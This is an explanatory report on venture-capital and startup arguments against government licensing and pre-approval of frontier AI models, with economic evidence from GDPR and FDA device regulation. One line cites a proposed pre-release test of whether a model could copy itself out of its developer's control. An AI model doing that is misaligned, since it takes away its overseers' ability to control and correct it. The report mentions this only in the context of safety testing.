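# Venture-capital and "Little Tech" arguments against licensing and pre-approval of frontier AI models

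## What licensing and pre-approval are, and who speaks for "Little Tech"

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Since 2023, lawmakers, researchers and some AI executives in the United States have proposed requiring developers to get permission before they build or release one. Under licensing, a developer needs a government permit to build or release a class of models, and officials can refuse or withdraw the permit. Under pre-approval, a developer may not release a particular model until a government body, or someone it appoints, has tested or cleared the model.

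Much of the organised opposition comes from venture-capital investors and startup groups who say they speak for "Little Tech", meaning technology startups as a political interest separate from the largest technology companies. In June 2024 Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, offered on its behalf to speak for little tech in Washington in *Why YC went to DC*. A month later Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz adopted the phrase for their venture firm's political agenda in *The Little Tech Agenda*.

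### From publishing a document to holding a licence

Take an imaginary company, Larch, that has finished training a model and plans to release it on 1 March.

The mildest duty requires Larch to publish a document online describing how it tests for dangerous capabilities and what it found in this model. Officials may fine Larch if the document is missing or false, but nobody outside the company can decide whether the model is released. A duty to report incidents adds work after the release, so it doesn't change the March date. If someone uses the model in April to break into a hospital's network, Larch has to tell a named agency within a set number of days.

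In an audit, Larch hires a private firm and opens its records to it, and the firm reports on whether Larch did what it had promised. Matt Perault, head of AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, once worked on an assessment of this kind at Facebook. In a 2025 podcast, Frazier, Perault and Patja's *Matt Perault on the Little Tech Agenda*, he recalled that the auditor's fee was only part of the expense, because someone inside the company also had to arrange the meetings, find the documents and explain the procedures. A yearly audit of Larch's practices cannot delay the release, but if the law requires a finished audit before release, Larch's timetable depends on how soon an auditor is free.

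The next step is a government test. Larch hands the model to a public laboratory, whose staff try to get its help with, say, a cyberattack or a biological weapon. If Larch's only duty is to submit the model, it can release on 1 March whatever the testers find, though it may face bad press or lawsuits. Under pre-approval, Larch must wait for an answer, and the agency can refuse, ask for changes, or take until the summer to reply. Lawmakers can treat silence after a fixed number of days as consent, so that an understaffed agency can't block a release just by failing to reply.

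A licence covers more because it applies to the company. If the law covers building models as well as releasing them, Larch needs its licence before training begins. Officials can set conditions on the licence, decline to renew it or revoke it, and losing it would stop this model and every later one in the same class. A government can also get much the same result without a statute by running a "voluntary" review that no developer can in practice refuse, which opponents call de facto licensing.

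Many of the disputed bills require neither a licence nor prior approval. As enacted, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would also have required audits and forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Developers would have judged that risk themselves, though the state attorney general could have sued them. The federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would go further and bar developers from deploying an advanced system unless they took part in a federal testing programme.

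Much of the dispute depends on this difference. The concern that large companies will capture a regulator is most serious where an official can refuse approval, because Larch's rivals could gain from influencing that decision. They gain little from influencing an agency that only receives reports. The objection about cost applies at every level, and the disagreement is about how large the costs are and who bears them. So startup groups overstate their case when they call a reporting law a licence, and defenders avoid a serious objection when they describe mandatory approval as mere transparency.

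Andreessen Horowitz does not dwell on the distinction between a publishing duty and a licence because it holds that law should regulate harmful uses of AI and leave development alone. Perault told Frazier and colleagues that regulating model development is "just a tax on math". On that view the two differ only in degree, but supporters of the lighter laws consider a licence fundamentally different because it lets the state stop a release. *Startup Policy Agenda* (2025), from the startup advocacy group Engine, likewise lists third-party audits and licensing requirements together as examples of costs that would make it hard for AI startups to grow.

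### Who the law covers, and what "open weights" means

Whether a law covers a startup depends on its coverage threshold, the figure above which it applies. Lawmakers have based thresholds on the amount of computation used to train the model, the cost of the training run, and the developer's revenue or spending. Several American bills set the computing threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations. Suppose Larch used three times that amount but has only $40 million in annual revenue. A law with only the computing threshold would cover Larch, but if the law also applied only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, it would exempt Larch and nearly every other company that anyone would call a startup.

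Perault objects that it is hard to draw a good line between small and large companies. AI companies need expensive computers and scarce staff from the start, so investors sometimes put very large sums into them early, and a small company can look big if lawmakers measure its market value or the investment it has received. Kevin Frazier, his interviewer, added that a threshold gives a growing company a reason to stay below it. Both points have some force, but the first is much stronger against a test of valuation or funds raised than against a test of revenue, which a newly funded company usually lacks.

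Thresholds do less to settle the question of open weights. A trained model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Larch can keep the file on its own servers and sell access, which lets it watch for misuse, change the model or switch it off. If it publishes the file instead, anyone can download this open-weight model, run it privately and alter it, including by training it to stop refusing requests, and Larch cannot recall the copies. Many people in this debate call this "open source", although strictly that term requires more than the weights.

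Nobody can keep an open-weight model out of circulation once it is published, so people who fear misuse have the most reason to want a check before publication. A startup that will never train a frontier model may still lose if that check blocks one, because it may have built its product on weights that others have published. Engine lists this as one of the ordinary ways startups use AI, along with building their own models and paying for those of the industry leaders. Tan makes open models his first request to government and says the safety concerns about them have been "overblown" so far.

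### The four organisations

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is a venture-capital firm. It raises money from outside investors, buys stakes in young companies, and earns its return when those companies list on the stock market or a bigger company buys them. The firm dates to 2009 and invests from seed stage to growth stage in fields that include AI, biotechnology and cryptocurrency, according to a16z's *Response to the FTC and the DOJ's Request for Comment* (2026), a filing with the two federal antitrust agencies. In January 2026 it announced that it had raised over $15 billion, according to Axios' *Andreessen Horowitz raises $15 billion for new funds* (2026); all American venture firms together had raised $66.1 billion in 2025. The largest part of the new money, $6.75 billion or about 45 per cent, went to the Growth fund, according to *Andreessen Horowitz Raises More Than $15 Billion in New Funds*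 (2026) from Cooley, the law firm that advised on the funds.

That share affects what "little" means. In an interview for the Technology Policy Institute's *Little Tech, Big Challenges* (2025), Perault described companies that might consist of a founder and an engineer, but said the firm also backs later-stage companies with more mature legal and policy teams. Engine puts the average seed-stage startup's budget at about $55,000 a month, or $660,000 a year. No company of that size trains a frontier model, so any startup that a frontier law applies to directly will be heavily funded.

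The firm also spends on elections. Fortune (2025) reported that a16z and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, were backing Leading the Future, a $100 million network of super PACs, which are committees that can raise and spend unlimited money if they stay independent of candidates. The network supports politicians friendly to AI and opposes those it thinks are holding the industry back. Brockman's support is surprising for a campaign against incumbents, because OpenAI is one of the companies that licensing would supposedly protect.

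Y Combinator (YC) is an accelerator, which means it makes a small early investment in each startup in return for a share of the company, and coaches the founders. In 2024 Tan said YC's community included 5,000 startups. He expected YC to fund more than 500 that year out of 50,000 applications, almost all of them related to AI in some way. Like a16z, YC profits when its companies grow in value.

The two investors are partners in the American Innovators Network, a lobbying coalition that started on 2 April 2025. Axios' *Little Tech launches new policy coalition* (2025) listed the AI-related companies Anyscale, Exowatt and Sourcegraph alongside them. Within weeks the coalition sent New York legislators a memo against the RAISE Act and other AI bills, as City & State New York reported in *'Little tech' lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025). A year later the American Innovators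 Network (2026) listed 31 partners. Most are startups, but one is Speedrun, a16z's own startup programme, so the firm appears twice. Neither that list nor the coalition's launch statement shows how much any partner contributes.

Engine, a nonprofit, has done this kind of advocacy the longest, since 2011. In its 2025 agenda, it stresses that it is neither a trade association with members nor an investor with portfolio companies, and says that no one can credibly speak for all of "Little Tech". On its website, Engine identifies its funders only as technology companies and philanthropic organisations, and describes itself as independent of them. ProPublica's *Engine Advocacy*, a digest of tax filings, shows that the group's lobbying arm had a modest revenue of $812,360 in 2024, 99.7 per cent of it from contributions.

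Some of those funders have been very large companies. The Intercept's *An Advocacy Group for Startups Is Funded by Google* (2018) covered a critical report by the Campaign for Accountability that traced Google's support back to 2013. The Campaign for Accountability itself took major funding from Oracle, then Google's opponent in a long lawsuit. Engine named Apple, Facebook and the Koch and Knight foundations among its other donors, and answered that it had disagreed with Google before, most clearly over net neutrality in 2014. The donor list explains why people ask about Engine's funding, but it is eight years old and doesn't show who funds Engine today.

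### Where they part on antitrust

YC and a16z both say that large companies use government to shut out small ones. They disagree about what government should do to the large companies.

In *Testimony of Garry Tan*, delivered to a Senate antitrust subcommittee, Tan (2025) called for vigorous enforcement of existing law and for new legislation aimed at the largest platforms. He wanted Congress to require dominant firms to open their programming interfaces to startups, make their products work with competitors' products, and stop favouring their own services. One example was Beeper, a YC company whose app connected rival messaging systems until Apple's restrictions shut it out. Tan (2025) did not seek break-ups in every case, and told the senators in written answers that Apple would not necessarily have to divest anything, only lift its block. YC went further in the Google search case, where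 it asked for a forced spin-off of Android if Google failed to comply with milder remedies, according to Search Engine World's *Y Combinator Files Scathing Amicus Brief*.

a16z's position is narrower. Perault told Frazier and colleagues that agencies should have the money and skill to enforce existing antitrust law, and that it was not clear a "radical revamp" was needed. He wanted agencies to allow mergers that help competition. The firm's founders were blunter in their 2024 manifesto, which complained that regulators were "punitively" blocking big companies from buying startups. David Karpf, a professor at George Washington University, pointed to that line in Gazetteer SF's *Mr. Tan goes to Washington* (an April 2025 report on YC's lobbying trip) and argued that the whole movement, Tan included, is really about letting investors cash out. Charles Hudson, an early-stage investor, doubted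 this in the same article, since big companies now build so much in-house that they are less interested in acquisitions.

a16z is only partly allied with Big Tech. In a joint statement, *AI for Startups*, a16z and Microsoft argued that Little Tech and Big Tech can collaborate on policy. But in a 2026 filing, a16z asked the antitrust agencies to protect collaboration among startups and to deny the same protection to firms with market power in highly concentrated industries. Its split with YC is therefore fairly specific. YC wants new statutes against the dominant platforms, while a16z would mostly work with existing ones and keep acquisition open to startups. Engine's 2025 agenda has chapters on patents, tax, trade and many other topics, but none on antitrust.

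This affects how far to trust each firm on AI. YC has made powerful enemies by campaigning against Google and Apple, so it is hard to dismiss its worry about entrenched AI companies as a favour to those companies. It is easier to suspect a16z of doing them a favour, given who else backs Leading the Future. But both firms own stakes in AI startups and would gain from lighter rules whether or not their arguments are right.

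Venture capitalists and other "Little Tech" advocates make four arguments against licensing and pre-approval. The entrenchment argument is that any fixed requirement burdens a small entrant more than an incumbent, so a permission system would protect the companies it was meant to restrain. The compliance-cost argument is that tests, audits, lawyers and delays use up money and staff that a startup needs for its product. The open-weight argument is that developers who can't control or recall a published model may be unable to meet the conditions for release, so open publication would stop. The official-discretion argument is that officials with the power to withhold permission may act slowly, ignorantly or for political reasons. Critics of these arguments generally answer that the thresholds exempt all or nearly all startups, and that compliance costs little compared with training a frontier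 model.

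## The 2023 proposals to license AI developers and the entrenchment argument

The entrenchment argument became prominent in 2023, when some of the companies that a licence would restrain began asking for one. On 16 May Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI and a former president of Y Combinator, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what rules they would write, and Altman's answer, recorded in *Transcript* (Hendrix 2023), combined licensing with pre-approval. A new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. Every model would have to pass set tests before release, for instance to check whether it could copy itself out of its developer's control. Independent experts would audit the results. However, Altman told another senator that he wanted the licence for much more powerful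 future systems, not for the models of 2023.

Altman wanted the pressure of licensing to fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, while startups, researchers and open-source developers worked under lighter rules below a set threshold. He said a threshold based on computing power would be easiest to write, but he preferred one based on capability, such as whether a model could help create new biological agents. He raised the entrenchment problem himself in the same hearing in which he asked Congress for the licence, warning that regulation could impose a burden that OpenAI could handle and a smaller company couldn't. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, wanted a safety review like the one for new medicines. He called the problem regulatory capture and warned of rules so heavy "that only the big players can do it".

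The large companies did not all agree. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, not the technology itself, which is close to a16z's principle. She saw no need for a new agency, although she conceded under questioning that some tools might need a licence.

Microsoft took Altman's side nine days later, when its president, Brad Smith, published a policy blueprint, *Governing AI* (2023), and gave a speech in Washington on the same day. Microsoft thought existing law was enough for most AI applications, Fortune (2023) reported, but it wanted licences for highly capable general-purpose models and for the data centres that train and run them. Smith said the purpose was to make sure that "before such a model is deployed, the agency is informed of the testing", according to GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI's rewards and minimize its risks?* Microsoft had invested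 $10 billion in OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Calls for a New US Agency and Licensing for AI* (2023), so the two endorsements were not independent. The data-centre licence would also have benefited Microsoft, which rents out computing power, because a startup training a powerful model would have had to rent from a licensed operator or become one.

Some supporters of licensing had no product to protect. The director of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, told a House committee in June 2023 that the country might need a new body "to license AI software".

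On 8 September, the chairman of the subcommittee, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, turned the idea into an outline for legislation (Inside Privacy, 2023). The *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (AGORA, 2023) would have had an independent body license companies that build sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a company would have needed programmes for managing risk, testing before deployment, governing its data and reporting incidents, and the body could have audited it. Four days later Smith (2023) told senators that the framework embraced many of Microsoft's principles, but Congress never enacted it.

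Hawley had at least partly changed his mind. In May he had told the witnesses that agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they regulate, and that he would rather let injured people sue. The framework required a licence but also allowed private lawsuits. It set strict conflict-of-interest rules for the licensing body's staff, expressly to limit industry control.

The framework did not include Altman's exemption. It has no threshold for computing power, training cost or revenue, and its second group could easily have covered a very small company. Suppose a startup was training its own facial-recognition model on $55,000 a month, the average seed-stage budget that Engine reports. If it had waited six months for a licence, it would have spent $330,000 with nothing to sell. Later bills had thresholds that dealt with this case, but in 2023 startup investors had good reason to think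 the proposals applied to developers of every size.

### "A government-protected cartel"

Marc Andreessen replied in the summer on an a16z podcast. "Big companies basically want a government-protected cartel," he said (Confino, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies'*). He thought they wanted a business that nobody could enter without fleets of lawyers, former officials on the payroll and a long compliance checklist. He also thought they wanted protection from open-source developers as well as startups. When Confino asked which companies he meant, an a16z spokesperson declined to give examples.

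Andreessen took his theory of how this happens from the economist Bruce Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists campaigned to ban alcohol because they sincerely believed it was wicked, and bootleggers wanted the same ban because they would profit from selling illegal liquor. The Baptists supply the moral case for the law, and the two groups never have to meet. In Andreessen's version, the people who fear AI are the Baptists and the large companies that ask for regulation are the bootleggers.

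Andreessen's example was the Dodd-Frank Act, the banking law Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis to deal with banks that were too big to fail. He said that lawyers and lobbyists had shaped much of it and that the same giant banks came out on top. Confino agreed that the same banks still dominated Wall Street. But they had dominated it before the law too, so their continued dominance doesn't show that Dodd-Frank kept competitors out. Showing that would require knowing how many new banks would have opened without the law, which is a question for economic studies of regulated industries.

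In 2024 a16z made the accusation more specific in a Wall Street Journal op-ed. The Department of Homeland Security had just appointed a 22-member board to advise on AI safety in critical infrastructure. No member represented a startup, and the smallest organisation on the board was worth around $1 billion. The op-ed quoted Smith, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on the need for controls, and concluded that "the true purpose is to suppress open-source innovation and deter competitive startups". As a precedent, it cited Microsoft, which dominated operating systems in the 1990s and early 2000s and questioned the security of its free rival Linux.

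The complaint about who was invited to the board is fair, since people who are absent from a discussion can't point out how a rule would burden them. But the invitations are weak evidence about the board's purpose. The board could only advise, it dealt with infrastructure such as power grids, and a department worried about that infrastructure might well invite large organisations first.

That July, Andreessen and Horowitz broadened the complaint into a general theory of business history. They wrote that successful companies begin as startups and then "pull the rope ladder up behind them" by seeking laws that newcomers cannot get past. They blamed this cycle for stagnation in the wider economy and noted that American productivity growth is lower now than before the 1970s. Blaming the cycle for stagnation is a large claim, since a fifty-year slowdown across a whole economy has many possible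 causes, and the argument about AI licences doesn't depend on it.

### The argument in steps

Put in order, the case that Andreessen and his colleagues make runs roughly as follows.

1. A licence would apply to startups that could otherwise compete with the incumbents.
2. Much of the cost of getting one is fixed, so a small company pays about as much as a large one.
3. Some startups cannot bear that cost and never enter the market.
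4. The incumbents can bear it, and they win the customers whom the missing startups would have served.
5. The incumbents foresee this, which is why they ask for licences and help to write them.

The first four steps are enough to conclude that licensing protects incumbents. The fifth adds the accusation about motive.

A small model makes it easier to see how much each step matters. Suppose a company enters the market only if

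expected profit > development cost + fixed compliance cost + (monthly spending × months of waiting)

where expected profit is what the company hopes to earn before paying for the items on the right. The figures in the table are invented for illustration, in millions of dollars, and the agency takes six months to decide.

| | Startup | Incumbent |
|---|---|---|
| Expected profit | 60 | 2,000 |
| Development cost | 45 | 1,000 |
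| Fixed compliance cost | 5 | 5 |
| Monthly spending | 2 | 50 |
| Cost of a six-month wait | 12 | 300 |
| Left over if no licence is necessary | 15 | 1,000 |
| Left over under the licence | −2 | 695 |

The startup stays out and the incumbent goes ahead, which is consistent with the entrenchment argument. But the startup could have paid the $5 million compliance cost and still kept $10 million. It stays out because of the wait for approval, which deters it only at five months or more. If the law treated two months without a reply from the agency as approval, the startup would enter with $6 million to spare. On these numbers, delay does more damage than compliance costs, although Andreessen talks mostly about lawyers and checklists.

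The result also depends on the startup's thin margin. With an expected profit of $80 million, it would still enter after a six-month wait. If development cost rose by a third, to $60 million, it would stay out even without a licensing requirement. The result depends on coverage too, because an exempt startup pays no licensing costs and faces no delay.

The accusation about motive looks weaker. The incumbent in the table loses $305 million to the licence, about five times everything the startup hoped to earn. That loss would make sense only if the licence deterred a great many startups of this size, or one that would have grown into a serious rival. Waiting may cost an incumbent less than the table shows, since it can move its engineers to other products and keep selling its last model. If waiting cost it nothing, it would pay only the $5 million, and Andreessen's suspicion would be much more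 plausible.

### Who would need the licence

The most common answer to a16z is that a sensible licence would never apply to startups. If only developers who already spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model need a licence, the first step of a16z's argument fails, and so do the steps that depend on it. Altman's proposal was limited in roughly this way, but the Blumenthal–Hawley framework was not.

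In a 2025 a16z podcast, *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, Perault said that people often try to reassure him that a rule "just applies to three or five companies". This doesn't reassure him, because a16z wants many companies building at the frontier, and designing a rule for five means assuming there will be only five. His colleague Colin McCune, who runs government affairs, described a meeting at which Biden administration officials expected only two or three companies to be able to compete and wanted to control those very tightly. This is only McCune's account of a private conversation, but Altman had said something similar in public. When Senator Cory Booker asked him whether concentration was dangerous, Altman said it had both dangers and benefits, and that one benefit was having fewer companies to watch.

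Perault's reply shifts the question from whether a licence burdens today's startups to whether it would stop one of them from becoming the sixth company at the frontier. By then the startup would be a different sort of business. Suppose it spends $500 million on development, expects to earn $600 million and spends $10 million for each month of waiting. The $5 million compliance cost is now one per cent of its development cost. Compliance and a six-month wait would reduce its expected profit from $100 million to $35 million, so it would still enter.

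If the agency turned down one model in five, the company's expected profit would fall to $480 million, less than the model costs to develop, and investors would not fund it. The incumbent in the table would still go ahead because it has a wider margin. So at the frontier, the startups' best objection is to an official's power to refuse approval or take a year to grant it. The objection is rather weak against a licence that any competent applicant could get quickly.

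Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff that any computing threshold would have to change as algorithms improved, and might go down as well as up. An agency with the power to lower the threshold could require licenses from companies that Congress had meant to exempt, and incumbents would have reason to lobby for a lower threshold.

Critics also point out that a startup faces much larger obstacles than a licence. Perault agrees, and thinks the expense of data, computing power and staff already pushes the market towards monopoly, so government should not add to the difficulty. A critic could conclude from the same facts that a licence would hardly matter, because the companies it might deter would not have entered the market anyway. Both conclusions are consistent with the model, because a licence changes the outcome only for a company that could just about afford to enter.

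Nobody had established how many such companies exist. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Perault for The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*, traced much of his disagreement with the firm to this question. If better models require ever larger training runs, only a handful of very rich companies will be able to build them, regardless of the law. If cheaper methods catch up, licensing could deter more companies, which strengthens a16z's case. Labenz also expected AI to become powerful sooner than Perault did, which made him more willing to accept rules on development.

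### Motives and capture

The bootleggers-and-Baptists theory doesn't imply that the Baptists are wrong, and a company that profits from a rule can also be right that the danger is real. Altman's stake in licensing was a reason to check his claims about dangerous capabilities with people who had no such stake. Some of those people, including Marcus, also wanted government review.

The incumbents' behaviour only partly fits the theory. IBM opposed a new agency. Altman had become less keen on the idea by May 2025, when he returned to the Senate and urged Congress to "keep doing the things that have worked for so long". Fortune (2025) called this testimony "worlds away" from his appearance two years earlier. A company that wanted licensing mainly to keep out rivals would have had at least as much reason to want it in 2025. But the politics of regulation had changed, and OpenAI may have stopped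 asking for licensing because it couldn't get it.

Capture can happen without anyone planning it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) names three conditions that make it more likely, and AI meets all of them: the technology changes fast, the industry knows far more than its regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Officials who know they lack expertise turn to experts, many of whom work for the dominant companies. In a small example from the 2023 hearing, Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules he had just proposed. Altman said he loved his current job and offered to recommend other people. Blumenthal said at the same hearing that an agency without money and scientific expertise would be no match for the companies' scientists.

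This is a stronger argument against licensing than the one about cartels, since it holds even if everyone is honest. But it supports giving the agency better pay and more technical staff as much as it supports having no agency. The framework's conflict-of-interest rules would have dealt with officials who hoped for industry jobs, but could not have given officials knowledge of their own.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central government regulator, complicates the entrenchment argument in two ways. First, it says large technology firms have often turned existing rules to their advantage instead of seeking new barriers, which doesn't fit Andreessen's account well. Second, it says groups other than AI developers might also capture an AI agency. Doctors, lawyers, universities and media companies all stand to lose from AI and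 could press the agency to hold it back. Licensing would then protect incumbents in medicine or law and hurt OpenAI as well as startups.

McCune's favourite comparison is with nuclear power. Senators had likened a licence for AI to the licence for a nuclear reactor, and Altman called it a great analogy. McCune replies that the United States has built two or three new nuclear plants in the fifty years since it set up its nuclear regulator. If the regulator is to blame, it held back the whole industry, including large companies. The example is a serious warning about official caution, but not evidence that licences favour large companies over small ones.

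Capture can also favour inaction. *Law Proofing the Future* quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who defines capture as the process "through which special interests affect state intervention in any of its forms". That definition covers both persuading a government not to intervene and persuading it to license one's competitors out of business. By this standard, a16z's campaign against licensing needs the same scrutiny as Altman's campaign for it.

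The firm has become milder about motives since the op-ed. Perault said in 2025 that the policymakers who favoured strict rules had acted in good faith, because they felt they had been too slow to regulate social media and didn't want to repeat the mistake. He objected to their methods. He knew of little economic evidence that licensing helps competition, and he thought existing law already covered most of the harms people feared from AI. He answered the objection that this means waiting for harm to happen by saying that most law works that way, and that we don't punish people for crimes they seem likely to commit. He acknowledged that AI might come to pose risks that existing law can't handle. Those risks are the whole dispute for someone who expects a model to help with a biological attack, because prosecuting the attackers afterwards wouldn't undo the harm.

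### Whom a16z speaks for

Critics also doubt that a firm like a16z can speak for small companies. After reporting Andreessen's attack on big companies, Confino noted that Andreessen was an early investor in Facebook and still sat on the board of its parent, Meta. Meta was publishing the weights of its Llama models by then, so it too had reason to oppose a licence for releasing them. Startups that built on Llama had the same interest, but Meta itself was a very large company. a16z has also invested in both large and small AI developers.

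In its 2024 op-ed, a16z presented Microsoft as the classic case of a dominant company that used security fears against a smaller rival. In November of that year, the two companies issued their joint statement on AI policy for startups. Their cooperation complicates the claim that incumbents want licences, since Microsoft had asked for them only eighteen months earlier and was now working with the best-known opponent of licensing. It doesn't refute the separate claim that licences protect incumbents.

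The firm defends its lobbying partly by arguing that startups would otherwise go unrepresented. Perault says that many of the companies a16z backs have no lawyer, no policy staff and nobody to read a bill, so they can't show up to object. He points out that when a few large developers negotiated voluntary safety commitments with the White House in 2023, their smaller competitors and future startups were not represented. McCune adds that one reason to lobby separately for startups is that their interests don't always match those of the largest technology companies.

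Perault also told The Cognitive Revolution that an a16z fund runs for ten years, whereas employees at a listed technology company typically receive their shares over four. The firm would lose money if AI products boomed and then did enough harm to wreck the market, so he says it wants rules that keep people safe. Labenz found much of this persuasive and disclosed that a16z had recently bought the network that carries his podcast.

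A long horizon gives the firm a reason to care about safety, but its interests still differ from those of a two-person company. A venture fund does best when one of its startups becomes very large, so the two diverge on rules that exempt small companies and cover large ones, such as those with a high revenue threshold. When Perault objects to a law that would cover only five companies, he is defending the interests of the next company to raise enough money to train a frontier model.

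## What happened to small firms when other industries were regulated

The entrenchment argument predicts that a new rule will reduce entry by small firms and leave the market more concentrated. Economists have tested parts of that prediction in other industries, mostly with a method called difference-in-differences. They compare firms or products that a rule affected with similar ones that it didn't, and calculate

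effect = (change among the affected) − (change among the unaffected)

If startup funding falls by 10 per cent in a country with a new law and by 4 per cent in similar countries without one, the law's estimated effect is a fall of 6 percentage points. That estimate is right only if funding would have changed by the same percentage in both places without the law.

### Europe's data-protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect across the European Union in May 2018. It governs how organisations use personal data, applies to firms of every size, and allows fines of up to 4 per cent of global revenue. Unlike a licensing regime, it doesn't require companies to get approval before they launch a product.

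In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman measured how the law affected venture capital. They compared European technology companies with companies in the United States and the rest of the world, using the funding databases Crunchbase and VentureXpert, according to INFORMS, which published the paper. After the law began to apply in May 2018, European companies got fewer deals and raised less money. The effect was much smaller in the two years before that, after the EU passed the law in 2016. It was largest for newer companies and for those that worked with data or sold to consumers.

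The published figures for this effect vary. ITIF (2018), a Washington think tank, cited an 18 per cent fall in the number of deals, taken from the first draft. In a later press release about an analysis by Wagman and Jia, DCI reported 26.1 per cent fewer deals a month and 33.8 per cent less money per deal. Together, those falls would cut total investment roughly in half (0.739 × 0.662 = 0.49).

The original study's main weakness is its comparison group. If an American fund backed a company in Boston instead of one in Berlin because of GDPR, European investment fell and American investment rose, so subtracting one change from the other counted the same money twice. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) found that American investors did pull back to some extent, becoming less likely to lead a funding round or to invest alone.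 The original study also covered less than a year after the law took effect, too short a period to show whether the money came back.

The most dramatic numbers come from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which followed 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It attributed the exit of about a third of the available apps to GDPR, and found that the entry of new apps fell by half in the quarters after the law took effect. Using a model of the app market, it estimated that GDPR would reduce app usage by about a third in the long run.

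Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that the study had no control condition and lacked a key variable, so it probably overestimated the exits. Without a control, the law's effect is hard to separate from that of other changes to the store at the time. If Google had cleared out abandoned apps in the same months, for example, the data would look much the same. The totals also count apps, not companies, so they don't show whether small developers did worse than large ones.

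Market concentration is closer to what Andreessen complained about. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) recorded which outside technology vendors more than 27,000 top websites used for tasks such as placing advertisements. In the week after GDPR took effect, the websites' use of vendors fell by 15 per cent for EU residents. The websites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so concentration among vendors rose by 17 per cent, and companies owned by Google and Facebook gained share.

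A small vendor could therefore lose business even if it complied cheaply, because its customers felt safer with a famous name. This is a different route to entrenchment from the lawyers and checklists Andreessen talks about. Johnson and colleagues found that the changes had faded in the market as a whole by the end of 2018, but persisted among advertising vendors, the category that regulators examined most closely.

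### Approval before sale

US medical device regulation is a closer match for pre-approval, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews individual products before companies can sell them. It sorts device types into three classes by risk. The maker of a low-risk Class I device usually only has to register its factory. For Class II, the company typically has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Class III devices, such as pacemakers, generally need clinical evidence and full approval.

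FDA regulation can be expensive for a young medical device company. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2025) cites a survey of 204 mostly early-stage firms in which FDA-related costs averaged $24 million for a Class II device and $75 million for a Class III device. These figures may be too high because the firms reported them themselves.

Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, studied which firms are willing to be first to market with a new type of medical device. Using Class III approvals from 1977 to 2007, she compared the first device in each new product category with the next one. The first device spent 7.2 months (34 per cent) longer under review. She estimated that such a delay adds at least 7 per cent to the total cost of bringing a device to market.

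The newness of the technology explained little of the wait. Implantable defibrillators, which correct dangerous heart rhythms, had been on the market for over a decade when the FDA put some redesigned models in a new category. The first models in that category still waited longer, although the agency knew the technology well. Companies seemed to lack a clear account of the evidence the agency wanted. Stern looked at nine types of device for which the FDA published its criteria after some companies had already applied, and found that later applicants got through review about 40 per cent faster, saving 6.1 months on average. Without such criteria, an applicant can badly misjudge what the agency will accept. In 2002 Acorn Cardiovascular believed it was close to approval for a device that shrinks enlarged hearts, but the FDA recommended a much larger trial, which took three more years and cost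 $30 million.

Among makers of cardiovascular devices, firms short of money tended to let others go first. The proportion of financially constrained firms was 25 to 52 per cent lower among pioneers than among followers, depending on the definition. *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) calls this pattern "consistent with" higher costs for such firms, but a small company might also avoid going first because it can't afford the research.

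New medicines also need FDA approval, yet small firms often pioneer them. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices*, which covered a 2015 draft of Stern's paper, reported that small firms accounted for 36.4 to 54.5 per cent of pioneering drugs but only 6.9 to 17.2 per cent of pioneering devices. So many pioneers can be small firms even under strict pre-approval. Stern points out that drugs are much more alike than devices and that the government has regulated them for longer, so applicants know better what to expect. But the two industries also differ in other ways, and she didn't isolate the effect of clear rules on who enters.

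Her thesis also has an unexpected result on regulatory capture. She examined how outside experts voted at 110 FDA advisory meetings on new products. Experts with financial ties to industry were 18 per cent more likely to support a new device, mainly because they voted for products made by competitors of the companies that paid them, rather than shutting those competitors out. Stern argues that an early approval eases the path for later, similar devices, including those from the company that paid the expert. She found no such pattern for drugs.

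### When the FDA relaxed its rules

Rogers (2025) studied what happened when the rules changed, which is better evidence about cause than Stern's figures on who entered under one set of rules. He compared twelve device types that the FDA had moved from Class III to Class II on its own initiative with three control groups: similar types that never moved, types that treat similar conditions, and types that moved only later.

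Entry by new firms rose by 600 per cent, but from a very low base. A typical type of device went from one new firm a decade to about seven. Companies that already made other devices also entered. Patents and new devices at least doubled with each control group used. The quarter of firms with the least regulatory experience submitted about 850 per cent more new devices, against about 50 per cent more from the most experienced, although the percentages exaggerate the difference because the inexperienced firms had submitted so few before.

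Rogers also checked whether the newcomers were subsidiaries of large companies. Among 20 new makers of spinal implants, only one was. Other companies bought just two of the 20 over the next thirteen years.

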